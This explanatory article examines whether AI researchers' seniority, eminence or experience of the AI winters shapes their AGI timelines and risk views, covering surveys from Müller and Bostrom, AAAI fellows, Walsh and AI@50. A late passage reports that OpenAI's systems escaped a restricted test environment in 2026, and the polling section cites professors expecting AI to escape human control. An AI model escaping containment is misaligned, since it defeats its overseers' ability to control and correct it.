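# How AI researchers' seniority relates to their views on AGI and AI risk

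## What do "senior", "winter-era" and "sceptical" mean here?

Artificial intelligence (AI) researchers disagree about when machines will match or surpass people at intellectual work, and about how dangerous that would be. As early as 1972, Donald Michie, who ran Britain's most important AI laboratory, asked sixty-seven British and American computer scientists how long it would take to build a machine with adult human intelligence (Müller and Bostrom, 2016, *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*). Later surveys covered conference authors, members of professional societies and the most cited people in the field. These surveys can be used to examine whether older, more eminent or longer-serving researchers answer differently from their colleagues, and whether those who worked through an "AI winter", a period of reduced funding and interest in AI, became more sceptical.

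Long experience in the field could make AI researchers more sceptical or less. In 1960 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of the field, expected machines to be technically able to take over every human function in organisations in "much less than 25 years". The historian Thomas Haigh (2023) quotes this forecast in *There Was No 'First AI Winter'* as typical of the early practitioners. Someone who has seen a few such forecasts fail might discount the next one. But veterans have also watched the technology progress for longest, and *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI researchers' guesses deserve attention partly because of this kind of experience. A researcher who saw decades of slow work and then a sudden run of successes could conclude either that breakthroughs arrive without warning or that booms end.

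### The two winters

The usual dates for the winters are 1974 to 1980 and 1987 to 1993. Accounts of the 1970s winter begin with the Lighthill Report of 1973, in which the applied mathematician James Lighthill advised Britain's Science Research Council against funding ambitious work on machine intelligence. That year the US Congress also barred the Pentagon's research agency, ARPA, from paying for work without a direct military use. The later winter followed a boom in expert systems, programs that encode a specialist's knowledge as rules. In *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, Haigh describes how companies found they had to hire new experts to maintain these systems, and how the market collapsed. The name dates from 1984, when Drew McDermott of Yale told a panel at the annual meeting of AAAI, the American AI association, that funding and interest could conceivably collapse and that some people called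 this the "AI Winter".

The winter-era cohort consists of researchers who trained or worked in AI during either AI winter. Someone who began a PhD at 23 in 1974 was about 65 in 2016, the year of two of the main surveys, and someone who began at 23 in 1993 was about 46.

A PhD date is only rough evidence that someone experienced an AI winter, and the start and end of the winter-era cohort are both unclear. Haigh doubts that the 1970s winter happened outside a few elite laboratories, since membership of the main American special interest group for AI rose from 1,241 in 1973 to 3,500 by mid-1978. People from the elite laboratories were the most likely to give keynotes and write memoirs, so their bad years came to be remembered as the whole field's. A student at a less famous university in 1976 may have seen a growing field. The 1980s collapse, however, began what Haigh calls a two-decade slump,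 and by that reckoning a student who started in 2005 belongs to the cohort too. Experiences also differed by country and specialism. AI funding in South Korea rose through the late 1980s and early 1990s, and researchers on neural networks, the approach behind today's systems, continued their work under other names such as "machine learning" and "pattern recognition".

### AGI, HLMI and superintelligence

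Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do roughly the full range of intellectual work that humans can do. Müller and Bostrom kept the term out of their questionnaire because they feared that existing terms would tie it to particular groups and opinions. Instead, they coined "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) for a machine that can do "most human professions at least as well as a typical human". One expert replied that he or she could not say what a typical human was. Müller and Bostrom also later thought they should have specified "most", since most professions are not the same as the professions most people work in. Walsh (2017) reused the wording almost unchanged in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*.

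Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) used a stricter definition of HLMI in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, under which it arrives when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". They wanted to capture what people mean by "general AI", and they noted that surveys with a less demanding definition should, other things equal, produce earlier dates. Their definition is broader than AGI in one respect, because "every task" includes manual work. They also told respondents to ignore aspects of tasks where being human is an inherent advantage, such as being accepted on a jury, and to consider feasibility, not adoption. In *Forecasting AI Progress*, Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022) gave most respondents a definition that falls between these two in strictness: machines that together can do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better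 than the median person paid to do them.

The conference-author surveys also include "full automation of labor", a milestone similar to HLMI but defined over all occupations rather than all tasks. It arrives when machines could carry out any occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. A forecast for one milestone cannot be used as a forecast for the other without some check that respondents treat them alike.

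Superintelligence is a higher bar still. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defines it as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". He counts social skills and wisdom among these fields, as well as creativity in science. According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, a 2016 survey of AAAI fellows used this definition. Müller and Bostrom had asked about something slightly weaker, machine intelligence that greatly surpasses every human in most professions.

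These differences could by themselves produce a false gap between generations. A researcher could, without contradiction, expect Müller and Bostrom's version of HLMI in 2040, Grace's version in 2060 and superintelligence in 2100. If a survey of veterans used the superintelligence definition and a survey of young authors used Müller and Bostrom's, the veterans would look sixty years more sceptical even if everyone in both groups shared these three forecasts.

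A timeline, meaning a respondent's forecast of the arrival date, is also rarely a single year. Researchers usually collect three points on a probability curve, either by fixing the probabilities and asking for years ("by what year is there a 50% chance?") or by fixing the years and asking for probabilities ("how likely is it within 20 years?"). A study of scepticism especially needs to include people who answer "never". Müller and Bostrom offered a "never" box but left those answers out of their averages. In the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues entered "never" as 100 million years, which kept those respondents in the analysis.

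### Three kinds of scepticism

"Sceptical" can mean doubting that AGI is near or possible at all (timeline), that it would be dangerous (danger), or that the danger deserves work now, ahead of other problems (priority). Writers on the subject often conflate the three. In 2016, for example, Oren Etzioni, then chief executive of the Allen Institute for AI, told GeekWire that the existential risk was "just improbable and hundreds of years in the future". This combines a claim about danger, that the risk is improbable, with a claim about the timeline, that it is hundreds of years away, and either could be true without the other.

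Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, is the clearest case of someone who holds one doubt without the others. In Etzioni's survey of AAAI fellows, he answered that superintelligence was more than 25 years away. He also thinks the risk is real and wants research on it well in advance, and he objected strongly when Etzioni counted such answers as evidence that experts saw no threat. *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* (Dafoe and Russell, 2016) compares that inference to ignoring climate change because its worst effects are decades off. It adds that Bostrom, whose book had provoked the dispute, thought the experts' median dates gave too little probability to late arrival. *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (World Economic Forum, 2014) takes a similar line. It predicts HLMI later than AI scientists tend to, but calls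 for safety research at once because it expects that research to need several decades.

People can also doubt that AI is dangerous without expecting AGI to arrive late. Marginal Revolution's *What Do AI Researchers Think of the Risks of AI?* (2015) reports Etzioni's main argument, which is that the dystopian picture "equates intelligence with autonomy". If that is a mistake, a very intelligent machine need not act on its own, whenever it arrives. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) contrasts two estimates of the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe, neither of which includes a date: 99% from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, and effectively zero from Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks.

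Scepticism about priority, meaning doubt that AI risk needs work now, is the kind that people most easily mistake for something else. The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015) quotes an unnamed leading researcher who worried about the threat no more than about "overpopulation on Mars". An overcrowded Mars would be a real problem, but nobody needs to work on it yet. A person could therefore make this comparison while accepting that AGI will come and will be dangerous.

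Good questionnaires measure the three separately. Müller and Bostrom told respondents to assume that HLMI will exist at some point before asking whether its effects would be good or bad, so even someone who had ticked "never" could give an opinion on the danger. Grace and colleagues did the same. They also showed respondents Russell's argument that a highly capable system will deliver "exactly what you ask for, not what you want". They then asked separately whether the argument pointed to an important problem, how hard the problem was, and how valuable it was to work on today compared with other problems in AI. This let respondents call the problem very important even if they thought other work was more valuable today.

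### Measures of seniority

Seniority has no agreed measure either, and different measures classify somewhat different people as senior. In the 2016 conference-author survey, Grace and colleagues defined it as the number of years since a person started a PhD. This is easy to find on a public CV, but it can overstate experience in AI. A physicist who began a doctorate in 1985 and moved to machine learning in 2015 would have about 30 years of seniority after one year in AI. The 2023 survey also recorded years in the current field, which can understate experience. Someone who spent 25 years on logic-based AI and then switched to language models may report only three years.

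Citations measure influence, and a 35-year-old researcher with one celebrated paper in a large, fast-growing specialism can have more of them than a 65-year-old professor in a subject where few people now publish. Whether the most cited researchers are also older depends on how the list is compiled. Müller and Bostrom took the hundred most cited living authors in AI, counting citations from all years, and described the group as "senior and older than the average academic". A list based on the last five years' citations could have a quite different mix of ages.

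Academic rank can miss senior people in companies, where much AI research takes place and a person may lead a large team without being a professor. Honours tend to miss newcomers, since AAAI makes people fellows for sustained contributions, usually over at least ten years. Haigh remarks that major awards "lag years behind research", and his history suggests that honours also follow intellectual fashion. Four of the first ten people to receive the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, worked in AI, and all four favoured the symbolic approach, in which a program manipulates symbols by explicit rules. After 1975 no one in AI received it for 19 years. A group chosen by honours may therefore lean towards one school of thought, and if its members disagree with young neural-network researchers, the reason could as easily be their school as their seniority.

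Age is the simplest measure for finding researchers who remember a winter, but it doesn't show when they joined the field. A 60-year-old could have started in 1988 or in 2014. The brackets that researchers choose can also hide when people entered the field. The earliest PhD bracket in the 2023 survey's comparison of risk estimates is "by 2003", which groups a student of the mid-1970s with one who started a decade after the second winter ended, by the usual dates. Even with perfect records, a gap between old and young could reflect their age, when they were asked, or the era in which they entered the field.

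### Response rates, bias and confidence intervals

The response rate is the share of invited people who answer. For the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues emailed 20,066 addresses, of which 18,459 worked. They received 2,778 responses, which is 15% of the working addresses but 14% of all the addresses, so it helps to check whether failed addresses are included in a published rate.

A low response rate biases a survey only if the people who reply think differently from those who don't, which is called non-response bias. Suppose 1,000 researchers receive a survey on superintelligence and half of them think the idea is nonsense. If 10% of the doubters reply, because the rest consider it a waste of time, and 30% of the others reply, then 50 of the 200 respondents are doubters. The published share of doubters is 25%, when the true share is 50%. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and long-standing critic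 of AI, was one doubter who declined to fill in Müller and Bostrom's questionnaire. He wrote of talk about imminent superintelligence, "It shows no understanding of the failure of all work in AI." Anyone looking for scepticism formed during the AI winters needs to count views like his. The bias can also run the other way, if people with no interest in long-term risk are happy to reply and the worried ones are too busy.

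A confidence interval accounts for a separate problem, chance variation in who is sampled. If 30 of 100 randomly chosen researchers agree with a statement, the estimate is 30%, and the usual 95% interval is 30% plus or minus 1.96 × √(0.3 × 0.7 / 100), or roughly 21% to 39%. About 95% of intervals computed this way from repeated samples would contain the true figure. With 1,600 respondents, the interval around 30% shrinks to about 28% to 32%. Respondents can still disagree widely when the interval is narrow. Grace and colleagues warn that the tighter band around their 2023 forecast came from a larger sample, while individual predictions stayed widely spread.

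The interval also doesn't account for non-response bias. In the example with the 1,000 researchers, the 25% figure from 200 respondents has an interval of about 19% to 31%, well below the true 50%. More replies with the same bias would only narrow the interval around the wrong figure.

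## What did the 2016 survey of AAAI fellows find?

In early March 2016, AAAI sent a one-question survey to 193 of its fellows on behalf of Oren Etzioni, also a fellow. Etzioni was reacting to press coverage of AI risk. The Guardian had recently likened humanity to children playing with a bomb, and Newsweek had warned in a headline that AI could wipe us out. He thought Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* had prompted much of this coverage, and that the book's evidence on timing was poor. He published the survey results that September in MIT Technology Review, as *No, the Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity*.

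The book's dates for human-level AI, including a 50% chance by 2040, came from Müller and Bostrom's poll of four groups. Etzioni named two of them, the participants in a conference in Thessaloniki and the members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence, and complained that Bostrom gave neither response rates nor the wording of the questions. He didn't mention that another group was the hundred most cited authors in AI, but they made up only 29 of the 170 respondents. The largest group was 72 people from a conference on AGI. Walsh points out in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* that they might be predisposed to expect AGI early. So Etzioni had a reasonable case for polling eminent researchers separately.

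### The question and the answers

The survey quoted Bostrom's definition of superintelligence and then asked, "When do you think we will achieve Superintelligence?" Eighty fellows replied over the next week or so, a response rate of 41%. Etzioni published only percentages, but they convert to whole people:

| Answer | Share | Fellows |
|---|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | 0% | 0 |
| In the next 10–25 years | 7.5% | 6 |
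| In more than 25 years | 67.5% | 54 |
| Never | 25% | 20 |

If the 80 respondents had been a random sample of the 193 fellows, the 95% confidence interval for the share who answered "never" would be about 18% to 32%. This is narrower than the usual formula gives for 80 people because they make up a large part of the group. The share among all 193 could be well outside that range if the 113 fellows who didn't reply held different views.

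The fellows probably chose from four fixed categories. AI Impacts infers this from Stuart Russell's description of his own answer, but allows that the fellows may have entered numbers of years, which Etzioni then grouped. With fixed categories, "more than 25 years" could mean either 2042 or the year 3000. One fellow added a comment: "Way, way, way more than 25 years. Centuries most likely. But not never." *The Beginner's Guide to the A.I. Apocalypse, 2016 Edition* (Carmichael, 2016) asserts that many respondents would have picked "several centuries from now" if they could. That may be right, but Etzioni quoted only one comment to that effect, so we can't tell how many fellows held this view.

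The survey also asked for a single answer, whereas Müller and Bostrom had asked for dates at several levels of probability. A fellow who saw a 5% chance of superintelligence by 2026, a 30% chance of it arriving in the following 15 years, and a 65% chance of it arriving later would naturally have chosen "more than 25 years", despite seeing about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence by 2041. Someone who was certain that it would take 500 years would have given the same answer.

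### How AAAI chooses its fellows

AAAI started the fellows programme in 1990. Members nominate candidates, and a committee of nine fellows, chaired by the association's immediate past president, generally selects five to ten a year, according to AAAI. The committee considers research, practical applications and service to the field. According to a call for nominations from AAAI (2024), successful candidates have usually contributed for at least a decade after their PhD. Candidates must have been members for the previous three years, unless they hold life membership, and a current fellow must write either the nomination or one of the references. These are the 2024 rules, and the details may have differed in earlier years. Because existing fellows choose new ones from among the association's members, the system is likely to favour people who have spent a long time in that community.

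The AAAI fellows of 2016 had particularly long careers in AI. AAAI's list of elected fellows has about 300 names up to 2016, and nearly half were elected in the programme's first four years, 1990 to 1993. If those people had the usual ten years of contributions when they were elected, they were already working in AI by about 1983, before the second AI winter began. Some had died by 2016, which explains part of the gap between the 300 or so elected and the 193 surveyed. AAAI also keeps a separate list of fellows who are current members, and may have contacted only those.

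The survey was anonymous, but 44 of the 80 respondents chose to identify themselves. Etzioni named four of them:

- Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning (the use of neural networks with many layers)
- Ed Feigenbaum of Stanford, a Turing Award winner
- Rodney Brooks, a leading roboticist
- Peter Norvig of Google

AAAI had elected the first three in 1990 and Norvig in 2001. Russell, a fellow since 1997, later said he had also taken part. Etzioni didn't reveal how any of them answered.

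Some of the best-known people in deep learning couldn't have taken part because they weren't yet fellows. AAAI elected Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio in 2020, and David Silver, whom it honoured partly for applying deep learning to games, in 2022. The fellowship included neural-network researchers such as Hinton, but it lacked several of those behind deep learning's successes in the years just before the survey.

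### From "more than 25 years" to "not a threat"

Etzioni added the 54 fellows who answered "more than 25 years" to the 20 who answered "never". He concluded that, according to 92.5% of respondents, superintelligence was "beyond the foreseeable horizon". The body of his article is mostly about timing. He ends by rejecting predictions that superintelligence is on the foreseeable horizon, and he includes its potential risk in a list of "valid concerns about AI".

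The flat claim that experts see no threat comes from the article's title and subtitle, which Etzioni may not have written, since magazine editors often write these. AI Impacts, which consulted the article in November 2019, cites it under a milder title, *Most Experts Say AI Isn't as Much of a Threat as You Might Think*. Even this title makes a claim about danger, which the survey didn't ask about. Journalists picked up the stronger message. Brown, in *A.I. Experts*, told readers that the results suggested "we have little to worry about".

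Etzioni had other evidence about timing. The Allen Institute for AI, which he ran, had offered a $50,000 prize for a program that could pass an eighth-grade science test. Carmichael reports that 8,000 teams competed and that none scored above 60%, even on the multiple-choice part. Etzioni also cited a test of interpreting simple ambiguous sentences, on which no program had scored above 48%. He conceded that surveys are "notoriously sensitive" to wording and to the choice of respondents, but noted that Bostrom had relied on surveys himself.

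Russell and Allan Dafoe, then a political scientist at Yale, replied in the same magazine. They objected mainly, and rightly, that Etzioni hadn't asked anyone whether AI was a threat. Müller and Bostrom had asked about the effects of human-level AI. According to Dafoe and Russell, more than half of the most-cited authors who responded saw at least a 15% chance that these would be bad or extremely bad.

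Russell's answer was a counterexample to Etzioni's reading, but it doesn't show how many other fellows agreed with him. At least two of the four respondents whom Etzioni named came to treat the threat as serious, which suggests that Russell wasn't alone. Norvig and Hinton both signed the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement calling for the risk of extinction from AI to be a global priority, and *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) quotes Hinton as saying in 2024 that he thought the existential risk was "more than 50%". Both men may have changed their minds after 2016, though, and their answers to the survey could have been anything except "in the next 10 years".

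Dafoe and Russell also observed that Etzioni's headline could just as well have been that 75% of experts think superintelligent AI is inevitable. The figure is correct, since 60 of the 80 fellows gave an answer other than "never", but "inevitable" is too strong. A fellow who thought superintelligence was 60% likely ever to arrive would reasonably have picked a period instead of "never". Still, Dafoe and Russell were parodying the original headline, and they fairly showed that the same answers can be summarized in an alarming or a soothing way.

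Their claim that the results were "entirely consistent" with Bostrom's is mostly right. More than half of the earlier respondents had put even a 50% chance of human-level AI more than 25 years away, so one would expect most people to give a distant date for superintelligence. The share answering "never" is less consistent. It was 25% among the fellows, but in the earlier poll's results, on the PT-AI conference website, it was 4.1% for a 50% chance of HLMI and 16.5% for a 90% chance. The fellows may have been more sceptical, or they may have been answering about a more demanding milestone. Walsh, himself a fellow, considered the question too ambiguous and the categories too coarse to support many conclusions from the comparison.

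Dafoe and Russell also gave a reason to be wary of eminent people's opinions. On 11 September 1933, Ernest Rutherford, perhaps the world's leading nuclear physicist, dismissed extracting energy from atoms as "moonshine". Less than 24 hours later, Leo Szilard invented the neutron-induced chain reaction. This shows that a great scientist can be badly wrong about his own field, but it is one case, and Dafoe and Russell picked it because of how it ended. Herbert Simon's 1960 forecast is an equally good example of an eminent researcher being wrong in the other direction.

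Etzioni's narrower point about timing still holds. Only six of the 80 fellows expected superintelligence within 25 years, so readers who got the impression from newspapers that AI researchers thought it was close were mistaken. But Dafoe and Russell weren't arguing that it was close, and neither was Bostrom, who says in his book that his argument doesn't depend on a breakthrough being near.

### Etzioni's reply and his later views

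Etzioni responded on 2 November 2016, in a note that MIT Technology Review printed below the criticism. He apologised for having quoted an anonymous fellow who compared Bostrom to Donald Trump, and said that Bostrom had accepted a private apology. He also said that he and his critics agreed that scientists should assess claims about AI risk using data, and that the media had misrepresented Bostrom's work. He wrote that "time will tell" on the remaining disagreements. He didn't answer the main objection, which was that a question about dates couldn't show that experts saw no threat.

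Other statements suggest that his own scepticism was mainly about priority. In late 2016 he told Carmichael that malevolent AI was "a reasonable thing to think about" on a scale of 50 or 100 years or more. In a 2020 article, *How to Know If Artificial Intelligence Is About to Destroy Civilization*, he proposed watching for "canaries", advances such as fully self-driving cars and AI doctors that would show human-level AI was getting closer. He thought there would be ample time after one of these appeared to design off switches and decide what AI must not do. Until then, he considered worry about superintelligence a distraction from problems such as unemployment and discrimination. Someone who expected little time between the canaries and human-level AI could accept his list and still want to start safety work immediately.

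In early 2026, Etzioni told GeekWire that AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on a user's behalf, were "still tools", and that reliable ones were "still a ways off". That October, in *Etzioni on AI* (2026), he described a debate with Max Tegmark, an MIT professor and prominent voice on AI risk. They disagreed about whether it was a case of rogue AI or human error when OpenAI's systems escaped from a restricted test environment that summer. But they agreed that companies can't be left to regulate themselves, and that AI systems should have only the access they need.

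### What the survey can say about seniority

The fellows were eminent, and most had worked in AI for a long time. Their answers show that few such researchers expected superintelligence soon, but not whether seniority influenced their views, because Etzioni didn't ask any junior researchers. If he had also asked 200 doctoral students in March 2016 and 5% had answered "never", there would be a difference between the two groups to explain. If 25% had given that answer, the fellows' scepticism would look typical of the field.

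A more limited but still useful comparison would have been among the fellows themselves. Etzioni could have asked for each person's year of election or PhD and compared the founding generation with people who joined much later, but he published no such breakdown. With only 80 respondents, the comparison would have revealed only large differences. If 25% of all respondents answered "never", two halves of 40 would need to differ by about 19 percentage points, or roughly 14 older fellows versus 6 younger ones, before chance became an unlikely explanation. The "younger" half would also have contained hardly anyone new to the field, since fellows usually have at least ten years of work behind them.

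### How the answers look in late 2026

None of the 80 fellows expected superintelligence within ten years, and when that period ended in March 2026, they had all been right. By late 2026, AI could outdo the best human experts at some kinds of intellectual work, but not in practically every field, which Bostrom's definition requires. This tells us little about which fellows were better forecasters, since the six most optimistic and the 20 who said "never" were equally right about the first ten years.

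If superintelligence arrives before March 2041, the six fellows who expected it within 25 years will have been right and the other 74 wrong. If it doesn't, the 54 who answered "more than 25 years" could still be right. So could the 20 who answered "never", although their answer can't be confirmed at any date.

One forecast from 2026 falls inside the period that only those six chose. In a July interview summarised by the podcaster Robert Wiblin, the philosopher Toby Ord gave 2038 as his median date for transformative AI, by which he meant AI that could take over the world and at least double the pace of scientific progress. He was arguing that AGI might be more than a decade away, although he couldn't rule out transformative AI within nine months. His milestone differs from the survey's, since AI might double the pace of science without being much smarter than the best humans in practically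 every field. His median also leaves a substantial chance that even transformative AI will arrive after 2041.

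## Do other polls of eminent or long-serving researchers show the same scepticism?

Etzioni had no comparison group for his AAAI fellows, but Müller and Bostrom put the same questions to four groups, including the most cited authors in AI, between November 2012 and May 2013. Other polls have covered founders of the field, fellows of an engineering society, computer science professors and the wider AAAI community. These polls are harder to compare because most used different questions.

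### Müller and Bostrom's four groups

Müller and Bostrom gave the groups short names:

- PT-AI: people who had attended a 2011 conference on the philosophy and theory of AI. Most did no technical work, and they were often critical of claims that progress would be easy.
- AGI: participants in two Oxford conferences on AGI and its risks in December 2012. Most did technical work, and they wanted the field to return to the goal of general intelligence.
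- EETN: members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence, which accepts only published researchers.
- TOP100: the most cited authors, according to Microsoft Academic Search.

The dates and the chances of superintelligence in the table are group medians. The figures for long-run impact are average probabilities, and some columns don't add up to exactly 100% because of rounding.

| | PT-AI | AGI | EETN | TOP100 | All |
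|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replies | 43 of 88 | 72 of 111 | 26 of 250 | 29 of 100 | 170 of 549 |
| Response rate | 49% | 65% | 10% | 29% | 31% |
| 10% chance of HLMI by | 2023 | 2022 | 2020 | 2024 | 2022 |
| 50% chance of HLMI by | 2048 | 2040 | 2050 | 2050 | 2040 |
| 90% chance of HLMI by | 2080 | 2065 | 2093 | 2070 | 2075 |
| Superintelligence within 2 years of HLMI | 10% | 15% | 5% | 5% | 10% |
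| Superintelligence within 30 years of HLMI | 60% | 90% | 55% | 50% | 75% |
| Impact good or extremely good | 41% | 53% | 61% | 60% | 52% |
| Impact more or less neutral | 23% | 12% | 20% | 19% | 17% |
| Impact bad | 17% | 12% | 13% | 13% | 13% |
| Impact extremely bad (existential catastrophe) | 18% | 24% | 6% | 8% | 18% |

On the date of HLMI, the most cited authors were only a little more sceptical than the AGI group. Their median was ten years later for a 50% chance and five years later for a 90% chance. The average dates for a 50% chance were almost identical, at 2072 for the TOP100 and 2073 for the AGI group. (A few people in each group named very distant years, which pull up an average much more than a median.)

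The AGI and TOP100 groups disagreed far more about what would happen after HLMI. The median AGI respondent put the chance of superintelligence within 30 years of HLMI at 90%, compared with 50% for the median TOP100 respondent. The AGI group also considered an existential catastrophe three times as likely.

AI Impacts' *Müller and Bostrom AI Progress Poll* lists the TOP100's dates as 2022, 2040 and 2075, which differ from the paper's and are exactly the dates for all four groups combined. This looks like a copying error, since the paper's dates match those on the PT-AI conference website. The error makes it seem that the most cited authors and the AGI group gave the same date for a 50% chance. AI Impacts also gives PT-AI's response rate as 43%, but 43 is the number of people who replied.

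### Eminence, age or interest in AGI?

Müller and Bostrom asked respondents to rate their own expertise and name their discipline, but not to give their age, so there is no mean age for any group and no way to compare older and younger people within the TOP100. The paper's only information on age is a remark that the TOP100 were older than the average academic.

The Greek researchers are the nearest thing to a control group for eminence. Müller and Bostrom class both EETN and the TOP100 as technical groups, but a person could join EETN without being anywhere near the world's hundred most cited authors. The TOP100 gave the same date as EETN for a 50% chance and a date 23 years earlier for a 90% chance, whereas they should have given later dates if eminence made people sceptical. The two groups also gave nearly the same chances of superintelligence and of catastrophe. Only 26 of about 250 EETN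 members replied, so this is weak evidence, but it suggests that the gap between the TOP100 and the AGI group has more to do with the AGI group than with eminence.

People who attend an AGI conference usually think AGI is worth pursuing, and they may favour different routes to it than other researchers do. When Müller and Bostrom asked which research approaches might contribute most to HLMI, 46% of the AGI group included whole brain emulation (copying a brain in software), compared with none of the TOP100.

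Interest in AGI explains the figures on catastrophe less well. The PT-AI group, which was inclined to doubt that progress would be easy, gave catastrophe an average probability of 18%, much closer to the AGI group's 24% than to the other two groups' 6% and 8%. Müller and Bostrom describe this as a difference between "theoretical" and "technical" groups, but by their own account the vast majority of AGI participants did technical work. Müller had also organised the conference the PT-AI group attended, and he and Bostrom had organised or hosted the two the AGI group attended, so some of these respondents had probably thought about AI risk because of one or both of them.

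Chance could also account for part of the gap in dates. A 95% confidence interval for the median of 29 answers runs from about the ninth-earliest answer to the ninth-latest, and the TOP100's dates were widely spread. A ten-year difference between groups of 29 and 72 people is therefore weak evidence of a real disagreement.

Müller and Bostrom worried that sceptics had not replied. They picked 17 non-respondents from the TOP100 group, pressed them by personal email, and got two more responses. On average, these two gave 2015, 2025 and 2030 as their dates for a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of HLMI. Their 50% and 90% dates were decades earlier than the rest of the group's. This is evidence against the idea that the non-respondents were more sceptical, but it comes from two people, and the other 15 still didn't answer.

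Respondents' comments give some idea of how much senior opinion varied. In PT-AI's *Questionnaire Experts Comments*, Benjamin Kuipers looked back over about 60 years of AI and wrote that "unknown unknowns" mattered most in judging whether and when HLMI would arrive. He compared HLMI with David Hilbert's hope of mechanising mathematics, which looked much more plausible in 1900 than in 1935, after Kurt Gödel had proved his incompleteness theorem. An anonymous respondent noted that past expectations of AI had been "very ambitious". But Stuart Russell thought current progress was rapid and that the field needed to take itself seriously, writing that it "is time to grow up".

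### Walsh's test with the same definition

Toby Walsh suspected that AI researchers outside the AGI community would expect HLMI later. For *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*, he polled two groups of experts in January and February 2017, using Müller and Bostrom's definition of HLMI. The first group was 200 authors from two general AI conferences, and the second was 101 robotics experts, drawn from authors at a leading robotics conference and from fellows of the IEEE, an international engineering association, in its Robotics and Automation Society.

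| | 10% chance | 50% chance | 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI conference authors | 2035 | 2061 | 2109 |
| Robotics experts, including IEEE fellows | 2033 | 2065 | 2118 |
| Readers of The Conversation, a news and comment site | 2026 | 2039 | 2060 |

The results fit Walsh's suspicion, as both expert groups' dates for a 50% chance were more than 20 years later than the AGI group's. But the AI authors, who qualified by having a paper at a selective conference, were also more sceptical about timing than the TOP100, the most cited people in the field. On the same definition, the AI authors' date was 11 years later.

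Differences in method could explain some of those 11 years. Müller and Bostrom let people choose any year up to 5000, whereas Walsh offered six dates from 2025 to 2100, plus "after 2100" and "never". Before asking for a date for HLMI, Walsh also asked people to judge which of 70 occupations were at risk of automation, and thinking about the work of a dentist or a choreographer might make HLMI seem further off. His dates of 2109 and 2118 are especially uncertain because he doesn't explain how he turned "after 2100" into a year.

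Müller and Bostrom left "never" answers out of their medians, while Walsh may have included them. This probably matters little for the 50% chance, because only seven of Müller and Bostrom's 170 respondents answered "never". Including them would move the overall median from the halfway point of the dated answers to about 52% of the way through. For the 90% chance, 28 people answered "never", and including them would move the median to about 60% of the way through, which could easily add years to the date.

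The IEEE fellows would be a useful group of veterans, but Walsh doesn't say how many took part or report their answers separately. He kept sending questionnaires to the robotics group until he had at least 100 replies, and he gives no response rate. The two expert groups gave similar answers, which would be some evidence that eminence makes little difference if most of the 101 who replied were fellows, but no evidence if only five were.

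### The "never" answers at AI@50

A quarter of the AAAI fellows answered "never" in 2016. An even larger share gave that answer at AI@50, a 2006 conference at Dartmouth College marking the fiftieth anniversary of the workshop that launched the field. Müller and Bostrom, who published some of the votes, report that every living participant of the 1956 workshop attended. The other attendees included many prominent researchers, a few theorists and some graduate students funded by the Pentagon's research agency.

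The organisers collected answers through wireless voting devices. One question was about the earliest date at which machines would be able to "simulate learning and every other aspect of human intelligence", and 123 people voted:

| Answer | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Within 10 years | 6 | 5% |
| 11–25 years | 3 | 2% |
| 26–50 years | 14 | 11% |
| More than 50 years | 50 | 41% |
| Never | 50 | 41% |

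Nine people, or 7%, expected this within 25 years. A decade later, almost the same share of AAAI fellows expected superintelligence within 25 years.

The question echoed the proposal for the 1956 workshop. *The Dartmouth College Artificial Intelligence Conference* (Moor, 2006) recounts that the proposal rested on the conjecture that a machine could in principle simulate "every aspect of learning or any other feature of intelligence". Fifty years later, two-fifths of the voters thought that no machine would ever do so.

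This result can't be attributed to the veterans, though. AI Impacts' *AI@50 Survey* cites a warning from the researcher Luke Muehlhauser that many of the voters were probably students, and that some may have taken "every aspect" to include consciousness. The published votes don't separate veterans from students, so they could hide a large gap between the two groups. If 30 of the 123 voters were veterans, for example, the 50 "never" votes could have come from all 30 veterans and 20 of the other 93 voters, or from no veterans and 50 of the others.

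Two more questions from the same day show how much the share answering "never" depends on wording. The organisers asked when people would understand the brain's architecture well enough to create a machine simulation of human thought, and 15 of 110 voters (14%) said never. When they asked about the brain's basic operations instead, 19 of 89 (21%) said never.

Some of the decline from 41% could be due to people who didn't vote on every question. If the same 123 people were present throughout, 13 of them skipped the question on architecture. Had they all answered "never", the share would have been 28 of 123, or 23%. That is still far below 41%, so the wording must have made a difference. For basic operations, the 34 missing votes could explain the whole decline. The questions also concern different achievements, since someone could expect scientists to understand the brain's architecture one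 day and still doubt that a machine will ever reproduce every aspect of a mind.

### Polls that didn't ask for a date

The polling firm Generation Lab worked with Axios and Syracuse University to survey computer science professors at leading American universities in 2023. Neither Axios nor Generation Lab reports a forecast for AGI. In the October round, 72% of the 216 respondents were extremely or somewhat optimistic about "where we will land with AI in the end", according to Axios' *Expert survey* (2023). This isn't evidence for or against scepticism about timelines, since a professor could be optimistic whether they expect AGI to arrive soon and cure diseases or expect AI to remain a useful tool and never become AGI.

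An earlier round that July and August, with 213 professors, dealt more directly with danger. According to Axios' *Exclusive survey* (2023), only about one in five said that AI would definitely stay under human control. The rest were split between those who thought it would "probably not" escape and those who thought it probably or definitely would. If the split was roughly even, around 40% expected AI to escape human control. These answers are hard to reconcile with what Cyrus Beschloss, Generation Lab's chief executive, told Axios, which was that "human-crushing AI" didn't concern most of the smartest people in the field, though the professors who expected AI to escape may not have expected this to be catastrophic.

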